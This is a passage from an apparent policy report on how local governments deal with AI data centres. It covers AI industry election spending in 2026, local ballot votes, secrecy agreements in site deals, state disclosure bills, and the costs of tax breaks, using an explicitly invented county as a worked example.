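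Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, extend this to AI. People influence a state explicitly, through means such as voting, and implicitly, because the state cannot run without their work, taxes, military service and cooperation. If AI systems eventually do much of the work, governments will draw more of their revenue from AI profits and have less reason to invest in people or answer to them. Elections could continue while governments faced weaker consequences for ignoring the results. *Gradual Disempowerment* also warns that taxing AI companies and sharing out the proceeds, the obvious remedy, would make citizens dependent on the state and give it economic leverage over them.

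*Position* (2026), which proposes a tax on tokens (the small units of text that AI models process), makes the same argument and concludes that governments should legislate before they lose the incentive to do so. Its claim that most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty is untrue of Saudi Arabia, but the rentier argument does not depend on it, since a rich state can also ignore its people.

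Researchers have long disputed whether oil income weakens democracy, because countries with weak institutions may simply be more likely to end up relying on oil. Norway was an established democracy before it found oil and has remained one. Extending the argument to AI is even more speculative, because it assumes that AI replaces most human labour. Kulveit and colleagues support this extension with a chain of reasoning but do not test it.

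A county is also a poor match for a rentier state because it has no army, state law sets its election rules, and people can move to the next county. If the invented county used the campus's $62 million to cut other taxes, each resident would save about $1,030 a year. A council that later turned against the company would have to ask voters to pay those taxes again. Residents share in the income and may vote to protect it, unlike in a rentier state, where the government stops needing its citizens.

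However, a government that depends on an industry can still regulate it. Loudoun County relies on data centres more than almost any other local government does, yet its board gave itself the power to refuse them.

### Campaign money and lobbying

Super PACs are American political committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections if they don't coordinate with candidates. According to Stan's *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (2026), those linked to AI spent $79 million on 68 House and Senate seats in the 2026 elections. The largest network, Leading the Future, drew much of its money from the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz and from OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. It wants light regulation and a single set of national rules that overrides state AI laws. Stan's earlier *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (2026) describes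 a plan to punish lawmakers who push state rules. A rival network, Public First, has significant backing from Anthropic and wants stronger safeguards.

The model came from the cryptocurrency industry, whose Fairshake super PAC spent heavily against the industry's critics in 2024. Such spending can work without changing many votes because much of its leverage comes from lawmakers' fear of becoming the next target, as White (2026) argues in *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways*.

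The 2026 election results gave less reason to fear the political power of AI money. Leading the Future's largest spending on a competitive general election was in South Carolina, where its committees spent $4.8 million supporting the Republican Darline Graham for the Senate. Graham lost to Annie Andrews, who had nicknamed her "Data Center Darline". Of the twelve competitive races called by 4 November, the side with crypto and AI money had lost nine. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

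The industry's one prominent success was ambiguous. In June, Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Alex Bores, a co-author of New York's AI safety law, in a Democratic primary for Congress, while Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety. The two networks had largely spent against each other, and the seat was going to someone who favoured regulation whichever of the two Democrats won.

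Win rates are a bad measure of what such spending achieves. Fairshake advertised victories in 86 of 93 races, but White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, found that it had won all 74 in which its candidate was a favourite and 10 of the 18 that were competitive. Losses can mislead too. Democrats did well across the country, with a net gain of 262 state legislative seats by 5 November (Bonatesta, 2026, *Voters favored limiting data center development*), and many of the candidates whom the AI committees backed in close races were Republicans, some of whom would probably have lost anyway.

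The AI networks also held back in the general election. Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, calculated a few days before the election that only 5 per cent of their direct spending had gone to contested general election races. They had put $50.7 million into primaries, including $21.3 million into the Bores contest. White's finding that nearly three quarters of the money went to competitive races also covers crypto spending and includes primaries. Leading the Future spent about $10 million in the general election, mostly on safe seats. That money did not change who won, but the winners will sit in the next Congress and know who supported them.

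If Culpepper is right that lobbying and deference matter more than donations, the election tested the weaker source of influence. Lobbying has no equivalent of election results to show who won. Kulveit and colleagues cite the tobacco industry, which for decades used its wealth to shape both policy and public opinion, an influence that nobody could have inferred from the results of one election.

### What voters did in November 2026

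On 3 November voters chose the restrictive side in 40 of 41 local ballot measures on data centres. They approved 27 restrictions and defeated 13 measures favourable to data centres, according to Bonatesta, writing for the election reference site Ballotpedia. The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected a review requirement for certain developments, including data centres.

Other counts differ, mostly because of timing and definitions. Trapnell (2026), in *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states*, also counts 41. Whalen (2026), in *Voters across the country reject data centers*, counts 33 restrictive results on election night, with roughly a dozen places still to report. Mahoney (2026), in *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects*, gives nearly 40 the next day. Miklian's total of 42 rejections in 42 votes cannot include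 Harwood. Some disagreement is unavoidable because each count depends on a judgement about which measures to include. Redbud Consulting's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026) includes voter-approval rules that their backers wrote to stop a data centre, so a rule about large developments in general may qualify because of its purpose. Similarly, the 17 "outright bans" that Liu and colleagues counted equal Ballotpedia's five full and twelve partial bans combined. Ruddock (2026), in *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost*, gives thirteen states where others give ten, perhaps because it includes places that voted earlier in the year or were due to vote in December. Voters favoured limits in all six votes held before November.

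The figure of 40 out of 41 makes the stakes look higher than they were. Nine of the 40 results were advisory, including all seven in Illinois. According to Mahoney, more than half of the measures began as citizens' initiatives, so they appeared where opponents were already organised. Twenty-one of the measures were in Ohio, where a campaign called Conserve Ohio had helped to draft many of them. Some towns banned data centres although nobody had proposed one there.

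Even so, the opposition was broad and crossed party lines. Mahoney reports that 77 per cent of voters in these contests rejected development. Polls also suggest broad opposition. In September 2025, 44 per cent of Americans in one survey said they would welcome a data centre nearby. In a 2026 University of Massachusetts poll, only 11 per cent would support an AI data centre in their community. The questions were different, so support may have fallen by less than the gap between these figures.

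These votes are a problem for a strong version of Lindblom's argument. Janesville, Wisconsin, lost its General Motors assembly plant in 2008, so one would expect it to be especially afraid of discouraging an investor. Its voters decided that any development of the old plant's site costing more than $450 million would need their approval. In Grove City, Ohio, the threshold is 50 acres, 20 MW or 500,000 gallons of water a day, and the invented county's campus would exceed the power limit fifty times over. Both towns claimed the right to decide, without refusing investment outright, after an open campaign in which everyone knew the money might go elsewhere.

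Legal and political obstacles had been growing well before the vote. In the first three months of 2026, local opposition blocked or delayed 75 projects worth $130 billion, about as many projects as in all of 2025, according to figures in Brookings' *Data center backlash signals a fight over AI power* (2026). The total includes both blocked and delayed projects, and a delay of a few months may cost a large company little.

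Culpepper's theory predicts all this, but it also suggests caution about generalising from it. Residents do best on issues like a proposed campus, which is large and local and needs a yes-or-no public vote. A county's contract for cloud services has none of these features. A procurement officer renews it, the important clauses concern data formats and exit fees, and it makes no noise that would disturb neighbours. The same is true of many special electricity contracts and of the terms on which a company may reuse data it collects from residents.

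If companies that win are taken to be powerful, and companies that lose are assumed to be powerful somewhere else, no evidence could count against the theory. One way to test it would be to look at towns that have restricted data centres and compare the cloud and electricity contracts of the largest companies with those of smaller suppliers and customers. If the largest companies got no better terms, the claim of hidden power would be weaker. Virginia's decision in June 2026 to tax data centres' electricity but keep their much-criticised sales tax exemption fits neither account neatly, because the exemption was well known.

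### Company towns, railways and electricity monopolies

Americans have dealt before with companies on which whole regions relied.

| | Company town | Railway | Electricity monopoly | Hyperscale campus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What the region relied on | Jobs, often housing | Access to markets | Power | Tax revenue, for some places |
| What the owner could withhold | Work and homes | A route or a fair rate | Supply, before regulation | New computers, future buildings |
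| Could it leave? | Yes, by closing the works | Hardly, once it had laid track | No | The computing can, the buildings cannot |
| Main public response | Unions, court rulings | State rate laws, then a federal commission | State commissions, then limits on parent companies | Zoning votes, moratoriums, special power rates |

The company town gave its owner the most complete control. At Pullman, Illinois, the railway-car company was both employer and landlord, and in 1898 the state's supreme court ordered it to sell the property it didn't need for manufacturing. Railways are a closer parallel to data centres in how companies chose locations. In the nineteenth century, towns borrowed money to subsidise railway companies because a town could be ruined if the line went through the next valley instead.

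The railways also raised the problem of a business too large for the government supervising it. In 1877 the Supreme Court allowed states to limit railway rates. Nine years later it ruled that states could not limit rates for journeys that crossed state lines, including many important ones. Congress created the Interstate Commerce Commission the following year. Similarly, by the 1920s many local electric utilities belonged to holding companies in other states, whose dealings a state commission could not easily examine. Congress restricted these holding companies in 1935.

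A mismatch between local government and a distant owner is an old problem, and governments have dealt with it by moving supervision up a level. That took years, and abuses continued in the meantime. The remedies were also designed to protect customers. The campus is more like a steel mill than a railway in this respect, because most of the invented county's residents are not its customers, who may be anywhere in the world. They live near it and may be helping to fund it, unwillingly, through their power bills.

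### Testing what may be new

Four features of hyperscale campuses might set them apart from these precedents. One is that they employ few people. The invented county's campus costs $20 billion and provides 400 permanent jobs, or $50 million per job. The Gary mill employed tens of thousands, who could strike and whose families made up much of the electorate. A workforce of 400 has little collective power in the region, and Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to weaken labour's bargaining position more generally. But a small payroll also reduces the owner's influence, because few voters will lose their jobs if the council says no. This probably helps to explain the results in November. Power stations and pipelines have also long combined large investments with few workers, so the small workforce is a difference of degree.

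In some cases, the speed of construction is more likely to be new. In 2024 xAI, Musk's AI company, finished a "supercomputer" in Memphis in 122 days, so quickly that it still lacked some environmental permits, according to an NPR story that Planetizen summarised. A council that meets every two weeks would have met eight or nine times. Memphis was unusual because the company moved into an existing factory. Elsewhere, the wait for new power lines slows projects, and opponents have also become faster to act. The risk is greatest where a company can reuse a building and bring its own power, because it then needs fewer of the approvals that give a community time to react.

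Distant decision-making is the weakest reason to call the problem new. U.S. Steel ran Gary from elsewhere, and railway directors rarely lived in the towns they bypassed. Unlike those owners, a hyperscaler can move the work to another site while leaving the data center open. How much this matters depends on what the county taxes. Revenue from a tax on electricity, such as Virginia's, would fall at once, while revenue from a property tax on buildings and computers would stay the same until the company let the equipment age.

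Supplying the government's own software is the feature with the least evidence behind it. Railways carried the mail and utilities lit the town hall, but generally on terms that regulators could review. Suppose that the hyperscaler seeking to build in the invented county already hosts the county's payroll, emergency dispatch and water billing, and that changing provider would cost $8 million and take 18 months. The council would be setting terms for a company that it couldn't quickly do without. The company would not need to make a threat, for the reason Lindblom gave, since officials can imagine a difficult contract renewal for themselves. Accounts of the disputes in San Marcos, Hill County and Loudoun do not mention any such pressure. A researcher could look for it by checking whether councils grant rezoning applications more often, or on easier terms, when the applicant is also their main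 cloud provider.

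## Getting the facts to the public before the decision

Opponents of data centres won most of the local votes in November 2026 after open campaigns. But many of the decisions that shape a project come much earlier, while a nondisclosure agreement (NDA) bars officials or landowners from revealing the project or its backer. Residents who learn about the project afterwards can still demand an explanation from officials, but by then the county may have sold the land or changed the zoning.

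### How a project arrives

A developer usually starts by comparing sites in several places. It approaches a local economic development office, often under a code name and through a shell company, and asks for an NDA before sharing many details. Talks may then continue for months or years before residents receive any notice.

| Stage | What usually happens | What residents could still change |
|---|---|---|
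| Site search | The developer compares sites under a code name | The county's general rules on zoning and NDAs |
| NDA | Officials or a development agency sign, often with a shell company | Everything, but they don't know about the project |
| Talks | Staff negotiate land, tax breaks, water and power | Nearly every term, if a leak or records request exposes the talks |
| Early votes | The council changes a definition, creates a tax district or approves a preliminary agreement | Whether the project can proceed on easy terms |
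| Notice and hearing | Residents learn the size and sometimes the company | Conditions, or the whole project if the council may refuse it |
| Final vote | The council approves the rezoning, land sale or contract | Afterwards, mainly state permits, power terms and the result of any lawsuit |

The early votes are easy to miss, as they were in Beaver Dam, a Wisconsin city of 16,000 people. Wisconsin Watch's *At least 4 Wisconsin communities signed secrecy deals for billion-dollar data centers* reports that on 1 December 2023 the city's development corporation signed an NDA with Balloonist LLC that barred it from disclosing even "the existence of the project". In July 2024 the city council voted 12–0 for a preliminary agreement with a second shell company, Degas LLC. In November it created a tax incremental finance district, which uses growth in an area's property tax to pay for development there.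 Neither agenda mentioned a data centre, although the November agreement itself did. The development corporation announced a "potential data center project" in February 2025, and Meta confirmed that it was the company behind it in December 2025.

Trent Campbell, who leads the corporation, says that for months nobody knew whether the project would happen. That is a fair reason for saying nothing in December 2023, but a weaker one for July 2024, when the council was already voting on an agreement.

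Two months after Menomonie, also in Wisconsin, signed an NDA with Balloonist, its council voted to define "warehousing" in the land-use ordinance to include data centres. Residents learned of a $1.6 billion proposal 15 months later. In response to their objections, the mayor put the project on hold and the council reversed the definition in January 2026.

### How common the secrecy is

The best figure on how common non-disclosure agreements (NDAs) are comes from Virginia, where Eric Bonds, a sociologist, and Viktor Newby, a student, sent freedom of information requests to every locality with an existing or proposed data centre. The University of Mary Washington's *Bonds and UMW Student Share Research and Perspective for Virginia Mercury* reports that 25 of the 31 localities had at least one NDA with a data centre company. Because Bonds and Newby asked every locality, the result doesn't depend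 on which places had already made the news. Some later reports have wrongly given the figure as 25 of 31 projects. It counts localities, so a county with one NDA and twenty data centres counts the same as a county with an NDA for every site. *The Secret Cost of Data Centers*, from Boondoggle, a newsletter critical of corporate subsidies, says 25 is probably an undercount.

Wisconsin Watch examined the state's seven largest pending projects and found NDAs in four. It also found secrecy without an NDA in DeForest, a suburb of Madison, where emails showed village staff planning with the developer QTS and a utility seven months before they announced a $12 billion proposal. In one email about when to seek approvals, the writer conceded that doing so without disclosing details would be difficult. A ban on NDAs would not have required the staff to disclose the plans.

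In Louisiana, the Gulf States Newsroom and Type Investigations used records requests to find at least 54 NDAs that elected officials had signed since early 2024. The count covers many types of project, so it does not show what share of data centres involved an NDA. Michigan Public's *Tech companies and local officials are covering data center talks in NDAs* describes a $3.6 billion campus in Rapides Parish, where at least five state senators, the parish assessor and every member of the board that negotiated the deal signed NDAs. The board approved the deal on 23 April 2026 with little public discussion, and the state announced it in May. Residents questioned officials at a town hall in June, two months after the approval.

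Pine Island, a Minnesota city of nearly 4,000 people, had a shorter gap between disclosure and decision. Officials and the developer began discussing a Google-backed project there in late 2023. A resident, Aubree Derksen, says in the Minnesota Legislature's *Nondisclosure agreements could become no-nos for municipalities* that residents found out in September 2025, four months before the city approved it in January 2026.

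These investigations show that secrecy is common, but they don't measure whether it leads to worse deals. Industry analysts at the Uptime Institute write in *Community backlash forces operators to rethink NDA use* (2026) that confidential talks can help developers get better terms on land and subsidies, or play one location off against another. A stronger test would compare tax breaks per megawatt in places that signed nondisclosure agreements and places that didn't.

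### Project Blue

In Pima County, Arizona, a county board and a city council voted weeks apart on parts of the same data centre project, code-named Project Blue. County memos from 2023 already named Amazon Web Services as the user of the campus, according to the Arizona Daily Star. The county had agreed to keep Amazon's role confidential for five years. KGUN 9's *After Project Blue, Pima Supes rein in secrecy agreements* reports that the county's nondisclosure agreement kept officials from explaining what the project was until a few days before the vote.

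On 17 June 2025 the county's board of supervisors voted 3–2 for a deal with the developer, Beale Infrastructure, which planned to invest more than $3.6 billion, according to Pima County's *Supervisors approve billion-dollar development deal with data center provider* (2025). The board also rezoned the 290-acre site. The Arizona Daily Star reported that the buyer was Humphrey's Peak Properties, LLC, and that the price was nearly $21 million. Residents could not have learned from either company's name that Amazon was involved. Its involvement became public because the county mistakenly sent a document to a local journalist who had made a records request.

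The company also wanted the city of Tucson to annex the site, which would have given the site enough water for cooling. After weeks of protest, the city council unanimously refused in August. The difference between the two votes suggests, but doesn't prove, that time and information matter. The city had its own water at stake, and one supervisor who had voted for the sale told AZ Luminaria (2025), a local news organisation, that the opposition had not changed his mind.

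Beale had signalled that it would drop the project without annexation. Instead, it and the local electric utility asked state regulators later that month to approve a power agreement for 286 MW. Beale also switched to air cooling. In December the county negotiated a binding agreement to secure some of the commitments officials had expected to put in the city's contract (Scott, 2025, *Chair Scott's Statement Regarding Binding Memorandum of Agreement Houghton Data Center Project*). Work on the site is under way. Beale expects it could complete the first phase by the end of 2028, and a related company has permits to pump 31 million gallons of groundwater a year (Kunichoff, 2026, *Project Blue aims for 2028 finish as data center proposals multiply*).

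The publicity therefore affected how the campus would use water, but it came too late to undo the land sale. If the supervisors had voted after the protests, the county's power over the land might have added to the effect of the city's refusal.

### Which reasons justify secrecy

Developers and development agencies give several reasons for NDAs, and most have some force early on.

| Reason | What it could justify hiding | Until when |
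|---|---|---|
| Rival companies | Location and timing | The company controls the land |
| Land prices | The buyer's identity and the parcels it wants | It has options to buy them |
| Trade secrets | Engineering designs | Indefinitely |
| Leasing and finance | The likely tenant and loan terms | Public notice for the tenant, indefinitely for the loan |
| Securities law | Facts that could move a share price | The company announces them |

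The best-known argument for secrecy concerns land prices. Jonathan Cotter of the Minnesota Chamber of Commerce told legislators that asking prices can rise quickly once owners know who is buying, and that projects needing several parcels are especially vulnerable. Suppose the invented county's campus needs 1,000 acres of farmland worth $15,000 an acre, and publicity pushes the price to $100,000 an acre, roughly what RCM Hill agreed to pay in Texas. The company would pay an extra $85 million, less than half a per cent of its $20 billion budget, and the money would go to local landowners. A single owner who refuses to sell is a more serious threat. Option contracts, which let the company buy later at a fixed price, deal with both problems, so once the company has them it no longer has this reason for secrecy. The argument barely applied to Project Blue, because the county owned the land.

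Competition between towns is a poor reason for a public body to accept secrecy. In *Nondisclosure Agreements Are Routine. Why Are They Controversial for Data Centers?*, Saxena (2026) reports that developers want to protect tenants' names, financing and engineering plans. Stacie McDonald, whose firm helps developers communicate with residents, says in the article that NDAs also keep nearby towns from learning which properties a developer is considering. The towns could bargain better if they knew one another's offers, so this secrecy benefits the company at their expense.

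Wes Cummins, chief executive of Applied Digital, the company behind the Rapides campus, gives securities law as the main reason for NDAs. A possible new campus can be "material non-public information", and an NDA helps keep officials who don't know the insider trading rules from breaking them. This is a real concern for a smaller listed company. But the company can remove it by announcing the project, and insider trading rules don't require it to wait for a board vote.

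Louisiana's economic development secretary, Susan Bourgeois, argues that NDAs make companies more forthcoming and bring more officials into the talks. Companies may share more about their finances under an NDA. But Pima County's procurement department signed one in 2025 for another campus, Project Gravel, and Ferguson (2026), in *What is Project Gravel?*, found no figures for daily water or energy use in the project's records.

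None of these reasons applies to the total power and water a campus will need, its noise, or the public money it will receive. A rival would learn little about a building's engineering from knowing that it draws 100 MW. West Feliciana Parish, also in Louisiana, agreed to a $10 billion data centre without NDAs. It posted the water and power agreements, land appraisals and signed contract online, so residents, some of whom still object to the project, can read what the parish promised.

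### What the rules require

Pima County adopted its NDA policy in September 2025 in response to Project Blue. NDAs initially last 180 days, and the county can extend them to a maximum of two years. Staff must give supervisors a confidential report on the project and publish its details, including the end user, at least 90 days before a county public body approves it or votes on it. The rule covers contracts as well as zoning. In September 2026, the county extended the policy to other land development projects and drafted a letter asking holders of older NDAs to accept the new rules within 30 days, AZ Luminaria reports. It also reports that Tucson's version allows NDAs of three years.

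Project Gravel shows a gap in the county's version. The developer wants to rely on a 1969 industrial rezoning. If the project meets the old conditions, staff could approve eight buildings without a vote by the supervisors, so a period counted back from a vote may never start. The project needs an electrical substation, which does require a hearing and a vote, but Ferguson is unsure whether supervisors could reject a substation that met the county's criteria.

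The county also requires extra study of projects that expect to use at least about 7.5 million gallons of water a month or need a large substation. Project Blue's groundwater permits allow an average of only 2.6 million gallons a month, so a campus of that kind would qualify because of its substation. A county that copied only the water test would not require the extra study for such a campus.

State bills mostly ban NDAs instead of setting a date for disclosure. Delaware's *Senate Bill 312* (2026) applies to state agencies, counties and municipalities, and covers data centres that use or could use 100 MW or more. It does not cover NDAs between a company and a farmer who is selling land. Its reach may also depend on whether officials apply the threshold to a whole campus or to each building. Each of the five buildings in the rejected San Marcos plan, at about 76 MW, would fall below it.

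New Jersey's bill is stricter. It covers property sellers and requires applicants to attest that the land deal involved no secrecy agreement. *Senate passes bill to ban secrecy agreements in data center approvals* (NJTODAY.NEWS, 2026) reports that a breach would bar the local authority from approving the project. A North Dakota bill would also penalize violations with loss of permits. *North Dakota governor says data center transparency bill not needed* (Beach, 2026) reports Governor Kelly Armstrong's objection that it makes no sense to punish a company because an official signed something illegal. New Jersey's attestation partly answers this, since the company would lose its approval for its own false statement. Armstrong also warned that a broad ban could prevent a state bank from keeping a loan applicant's finances confidential. An exemption for information that state law already protects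 would prevent this.

In Pennsylvania, Governor Josh Shapiro banned agencies under his control from using NDAs for data centre projects. The order doesn't apply to the townships and counties that decide most land-use questions. A bill covering both state agencies and local governments has won committee approval, as *Pa. Senate committee advances bill to prohibit NDAs in data center development* (2026) reports.

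| Measure | Main limit | Latest step |
|---|---|---|
| Pima County policy | May miss projects that staff approve | In force, widened September 2026 |
| Delaware SB 312 | Omits private land sellers and sites under 100 MW | Passed both chambers, June 2026 |
| Pennsylvania order | Omits local governments | In force |
| Pennsylvania Senate bill | Would still need both chambers | Committee approval, by 1 October 2026 |
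| New Jersey S-4304 | Sets no period for public study | Passed the Senate, 29 October 2026 |
| North Dakota SB 2406 | Penalises the company for an official's breach | Went before a special session, September 2026 |
| Minnesota HF4077 | Bars new NDAs but sets no period for public study | Committee approval; not law by late August 2026 |

Few of these bills have succeeded. By 21 August 2026, legislators in more than a dozen states had introduced similar measures, but only Delaware's had cleared a legislature, according to Miller (2026) in *US lawmakers push for AI data center transparency with limited success*. Miller attributes the difficulty to opposition from business groups. LegiScan's *DE SB312* records votes of 20–0 and 37–3 for the Delaware bill, which left the last step to the governor. Earlier bills on economic development NDAs had passed the New York Senate and the Michigan House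 but gone no further. Maryland's SB 853, which would have covered many types of developer, also failed, according to the Maryland Tech Council (2026), an industry group.

California took another approach in September, when Governor Gavin Newsom signed seven data centre laws whose requirements include disclosure of water use, according to *Newsom Signs Seven New Laws Regulating Data Centers Amid Statewide Backlash* (Maxwell, 2026). A duty to disclose applies even where nobody has signed an NDA, which would have mattered in DeForest.

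Companies have acted faster than legislatures to limit NDAs. Microsoft said in March 2026 that it would stop using them with local governments. Amazon announced in October that it no longer used them, and OpenAI made a similar pledge in the week of the November elections, keeping narrow protection for confidential business information. Saxena notes that the pledges cover a company's own agreements with officials but not always those of its partners and contractors. OpenAI's partners in a Wisconsin project had signed two confidentiality agreements with a state agency that still apply. If the developer or a shell company signs, as in Beaver Dam, the future tenant can keep its promise while residents remain uninformed. A council can close this gap by asking every company in the project to sign a statement that neither it nor its agents have an NDA with any official or landowner.

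### When the facts don't exist yet

Disclosure rules depend on somebody having studied the project's effects properly. In Rapides Parish, an outside study found negligible environmental impact, but officials would not release the study. Elsewhere, a study may be public but incomplete.

Courts can order a better environmental assessment. In 2020 Chile's environmental authorities approved a Google data centre in Cerrillos, a municipality in Santiago, over local objections about its use of groundwater during a long drought. In February 2024 an environmental court partly reversed the approval because the assessment had not properly considered how climate change would affect the aquifer. The court required the assessment to address this, but didn't ban the project or choose its cooling system. That September Google said it would restart the permit process with an air-cooled design. The remedy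 took four years, and it depended on residents having the means to sue and on Google not yet having built the project.

### A disclosure list and timetable for the invented county

*The Secret Data Center Buildout*, Noël's proposal from the campaign group Public Citizen, gives a minimum list of facts, including the developer and operator, the project's size, its water and energy use, and its financial incentives. The invented county could adopt a longer list.

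| Subject | What the county would publish (invented figures) |
|---|---|
| Companies | Landowner, developer, shell company and its parent, tenant |
| Size and power | Eight buildings, 1,000 MW in total, 400 MW in the first phase, and the planned power supply |
| Water | 2 million gallons a day on average, 5 million on the hottest day, and the source |
| Backup generators | 400 diesel units of 3 MW, with expected noise at the nearest homes |
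| Public money | $62 million a year in tax at full load, every proposed tax break, and $40 million for roads and water mains |
| Existing ties | The county's payroll, emergency dispatch and billing contracts with the same company |
| Documents | The NDA, draft agreements, and full environmental and power studies |

The county could allow a short NDA for facts that warrant confidentiality, and list its date, code name, signatory and expiry in a public register. It could also adopt a rule that Tucson's council discussed: if someone requests records that a company considers confidential, the company must get a court order to keep them private (AZ Luminaria, 2025).

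| Day | Step |
|---|---|
| 0 | Staff sign an NDA of at most 180 days |
| 7 | The register shows that the NDA exists |
| 180 | The NDA expires and the county publishes the full list |
| 210 | The company answers questions at a public hearing |
| 240 | An independent engineer reports on the water and power figures |
| 270 | The earliest date for any vote or staff approval |

The last step must cover land sales, tax districts, changes to zoning definitions and staff approvals. Beaver Dam's case gives a rough estimate of how much this would delay decisions. Counting from the date of its NDA, residents would have learned of the project in late May 2024 instead of February 2025. The council's first vote would have moved from July to late August, a delay of four to eight weeks.

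A county that acts alone might lose projects to neighbours that still offer secrecy. Steve Christy, the Pima supervisor who opposed the county's policy, said it risked sending the message that the county was "not open for business". West Feliciana's experience suggests that openness does not always drive companies away, but it is only one parish. A statewide rule would remove the incentive for neighbouring counties to compete for projects by offering more secrecy.

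The county could follow every step and still not give residents a chance to influence the result. One sign would be an agenda that lists an agreement with an unfamiliar LLC and leaves out the words "data centre". Another would be figures that only the company has produced. In Tucson, the city's published water and power estimates came from Beale. The city manager was not aware of any errors, but that isn't the same as an independent check. Other warning signs would be officials who cannot answer questions at the hearing because they signed NDAs, or a draft contract that obliges the county to pay if it withdraws.

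Residents could also compare the draft agreement on day 180 with the one the council approves. A single draft that goes unchanged for 90 days may have been good to begin with. But if no draft changes over several projects, despite specific objections about water or noise, the council is probably settling the terms before it publishes them.

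## Setting who pays and writing promises that can be enforced

Publishing a draft agreement gives residents a chance to object, but the draft must also specify who pays for the campus and what happens if the company breaks its promises. In the invented county, the council negotiates the taxes and the local promises. The utility negotiates the price of power, which the state commission approves or rejects. A bad tax deal would cost the county's 60,000 residents, while a bad power deal would cost all 500,000 of the utility's customers, many of whom live outside the county and can't vote there.

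### The county's tax deal

A tax abatement cuts or cancels the tax on a property for an agreed number of years. Suppose the invented county taxes property at 1 per cent of its value. The $20 billion campus would owe $200 million a year, as much as the county's entire present revenue. The company asks for a 70 per cent abatement, which would leave the county $60 million. (The $62 million in the published draft includes $2 million in fees.)

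The county would forgo $140 million a year, or $350,000 for each of the 400 permanent jobs. That is three and a half times the average pay at Virginia's data centres, which JLARC puts at about $100,000. Yet the $60 million would make up 23 per cent of the county's enlarged revenue of $260 million.

Either figure alone could mislead a council. The cost per job shows that the abatement is a very expensive way to create employment, so the council should not defend it as a jobs measure. The revenue share explains why the council might sign anyway and why it would later find it hard to offend the company. Neither figure shows whether the county benefits overall, which depends on whether the company would have built there with a smaller discount or none.

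| Abatement | County collects each year | Share of county revenue | Tax forgone per job | Pays off only if the chance of getting the campus without it is below |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $200 million | 50% | $0 | – |
| 30% | $140 million | 41% | $150,000 | 70% |
| 70% | $60 million | 23% | $350,000 | 30% |

The last column compares a campus that is sure to come at a discounted tax rate with one that might come at the full rate. If the county refuses any discount and still has a 30 per cent chance of getting the campus, its expected revenue is 30 per cent of $200 million, or $60 million. Granting the 70 per cent abatement brings in the same amount. If the chance is higher than 30 per cent, the abatement loses money on average. The comparison leaves out the cost of serving the campus, but local officials told JLARC that data centres need few public services, and the invented county's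 main outlay is the $40 million for roads and water mains.

The table also shows that a county that bargains well could come to depend on the campus. Without an abatement, the campus would supply half of the county's revenue, a larger share than data centres supply in Loudoun. The county would be richer but more exposed to a fall in that revenue, so it would need to save much of the money or spend it on things it could stop buying.

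The county's $60 million would shrink as the computers aged. The county could instead ask for a payment in lieu of taxes (PILOT), a yearly sum set by contract, of at least $60 million regardless of the computers' value.

### Whether the tax breaks pay for themselves

Companies that receive a tax break have an incentive to say it determined where they built. Their representatives told JLARC that Virginia's sales tax exemption on data centre equipment was a key consideration, and most rival states offer something similar. JLARC acknowledges that the exemption's importance cannot be determined precisely, but in 2019 it estimated that 90 per cent of the investment by companies using it would otherwise not have come to Virginia. *Georgia’s building boom for data centers comes with a cost for schools* (Jacobson, 2026) reports that University of Georgia researchers found that about 70 per cent of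 the construction in their state would have happened without its exemptions.

Virginia's figures show how much depends on this estimate. The Virginia Department of Taxation's *Biennial Data Center Retail Sales and Use Tax Exemption Report* (2026) says companies saved $3.2 billion in the 2024 and 2025 fiscal years. It expects their investments to produce $5.3 billion in state and local tax over five years, or $1.70 for every dollar of tax forgone. JLARC's figure was 48 cents, slightly better than the 41 cents for an average Virginia incentive. The results differ mainly because JLARC counted only the state's costs and revenue. About two thirds of the $5.3 billion goes to local governments, so the exemption benefits Virginia's counties but loses money for the state.

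The tax department's tables can also be used to test the 90 per cent assumption. With the exemption, Virginia and its localities come out $2.1 billion ahead. Without it, they would have collected full tax on whatever investment still arrived. If only 10 per cent had arrived, they would have received $858 million, and the exemption would have been a good deal. If 70 per cent had, as in the Georgia research, they would have received $6.0 billion, and the exemption would have cost them $3.9 billion. The break-even point is about 25 per cent. The department relied on company-reported figures that nobody independently checked, and it left out local tax breaks, so the true break-even point is probably lower.

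In the 2025 fiscal year, Virginia exempted $1.94 billion, or about $207,000 for each of the 9,395 direct jobs. That is in the same range as the invented county's abatement. Counting only the 1,610 jobs that companies reported adding that year raises the figure to $1.2 million per job, but much of the equipment went into buildings that already had staff.

The newest figures from other states come from Good Jobs First, a subsidy watchdog. Its analysis with the research group Policy Matters Ohio found that Ohio's exemption cost nearly $1.6 billion in 2025. Halbert (2026), in *Data center tax breaks cost Ohio schools*, puts the schools' likely share of that money at $374 million. This estimate assumes that Ohio would have had the same data centres without the tax break. If only 70 per cent had come, the schools' loss would be about $262 million, still a large sum for districts that neither granted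 the exemption nor could refuse it. In Georgia, Good Jobs First estimates that districts will give up roughly $300 million this year, from $3.6 million in Newton County to $35.5 million in Gwinnett.

States have also badly underestimated the cost. Texas expected to forgo $130 million in the 2025 fiscal year but lost more than $1 billion, and Virginia's loss was about 16 times its early projections, according to Bloomberg Government. Ohio's loss rose from $555 million to $1.6 billion in one year, and Georgia raised its forecast for 2026 by 664 per cent, to $2.5 billion, according to another Good Jobs First analysis reported by AutoInformed. Sales tax exemptions normally have no ceiling, so a legislature that approved one when a data centre used a few megawatts still forgoes the tax when one company fills a campus with AI chips. News From The States lists 14 states that did not disclose their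 losses, so legislators there could not see the increase.

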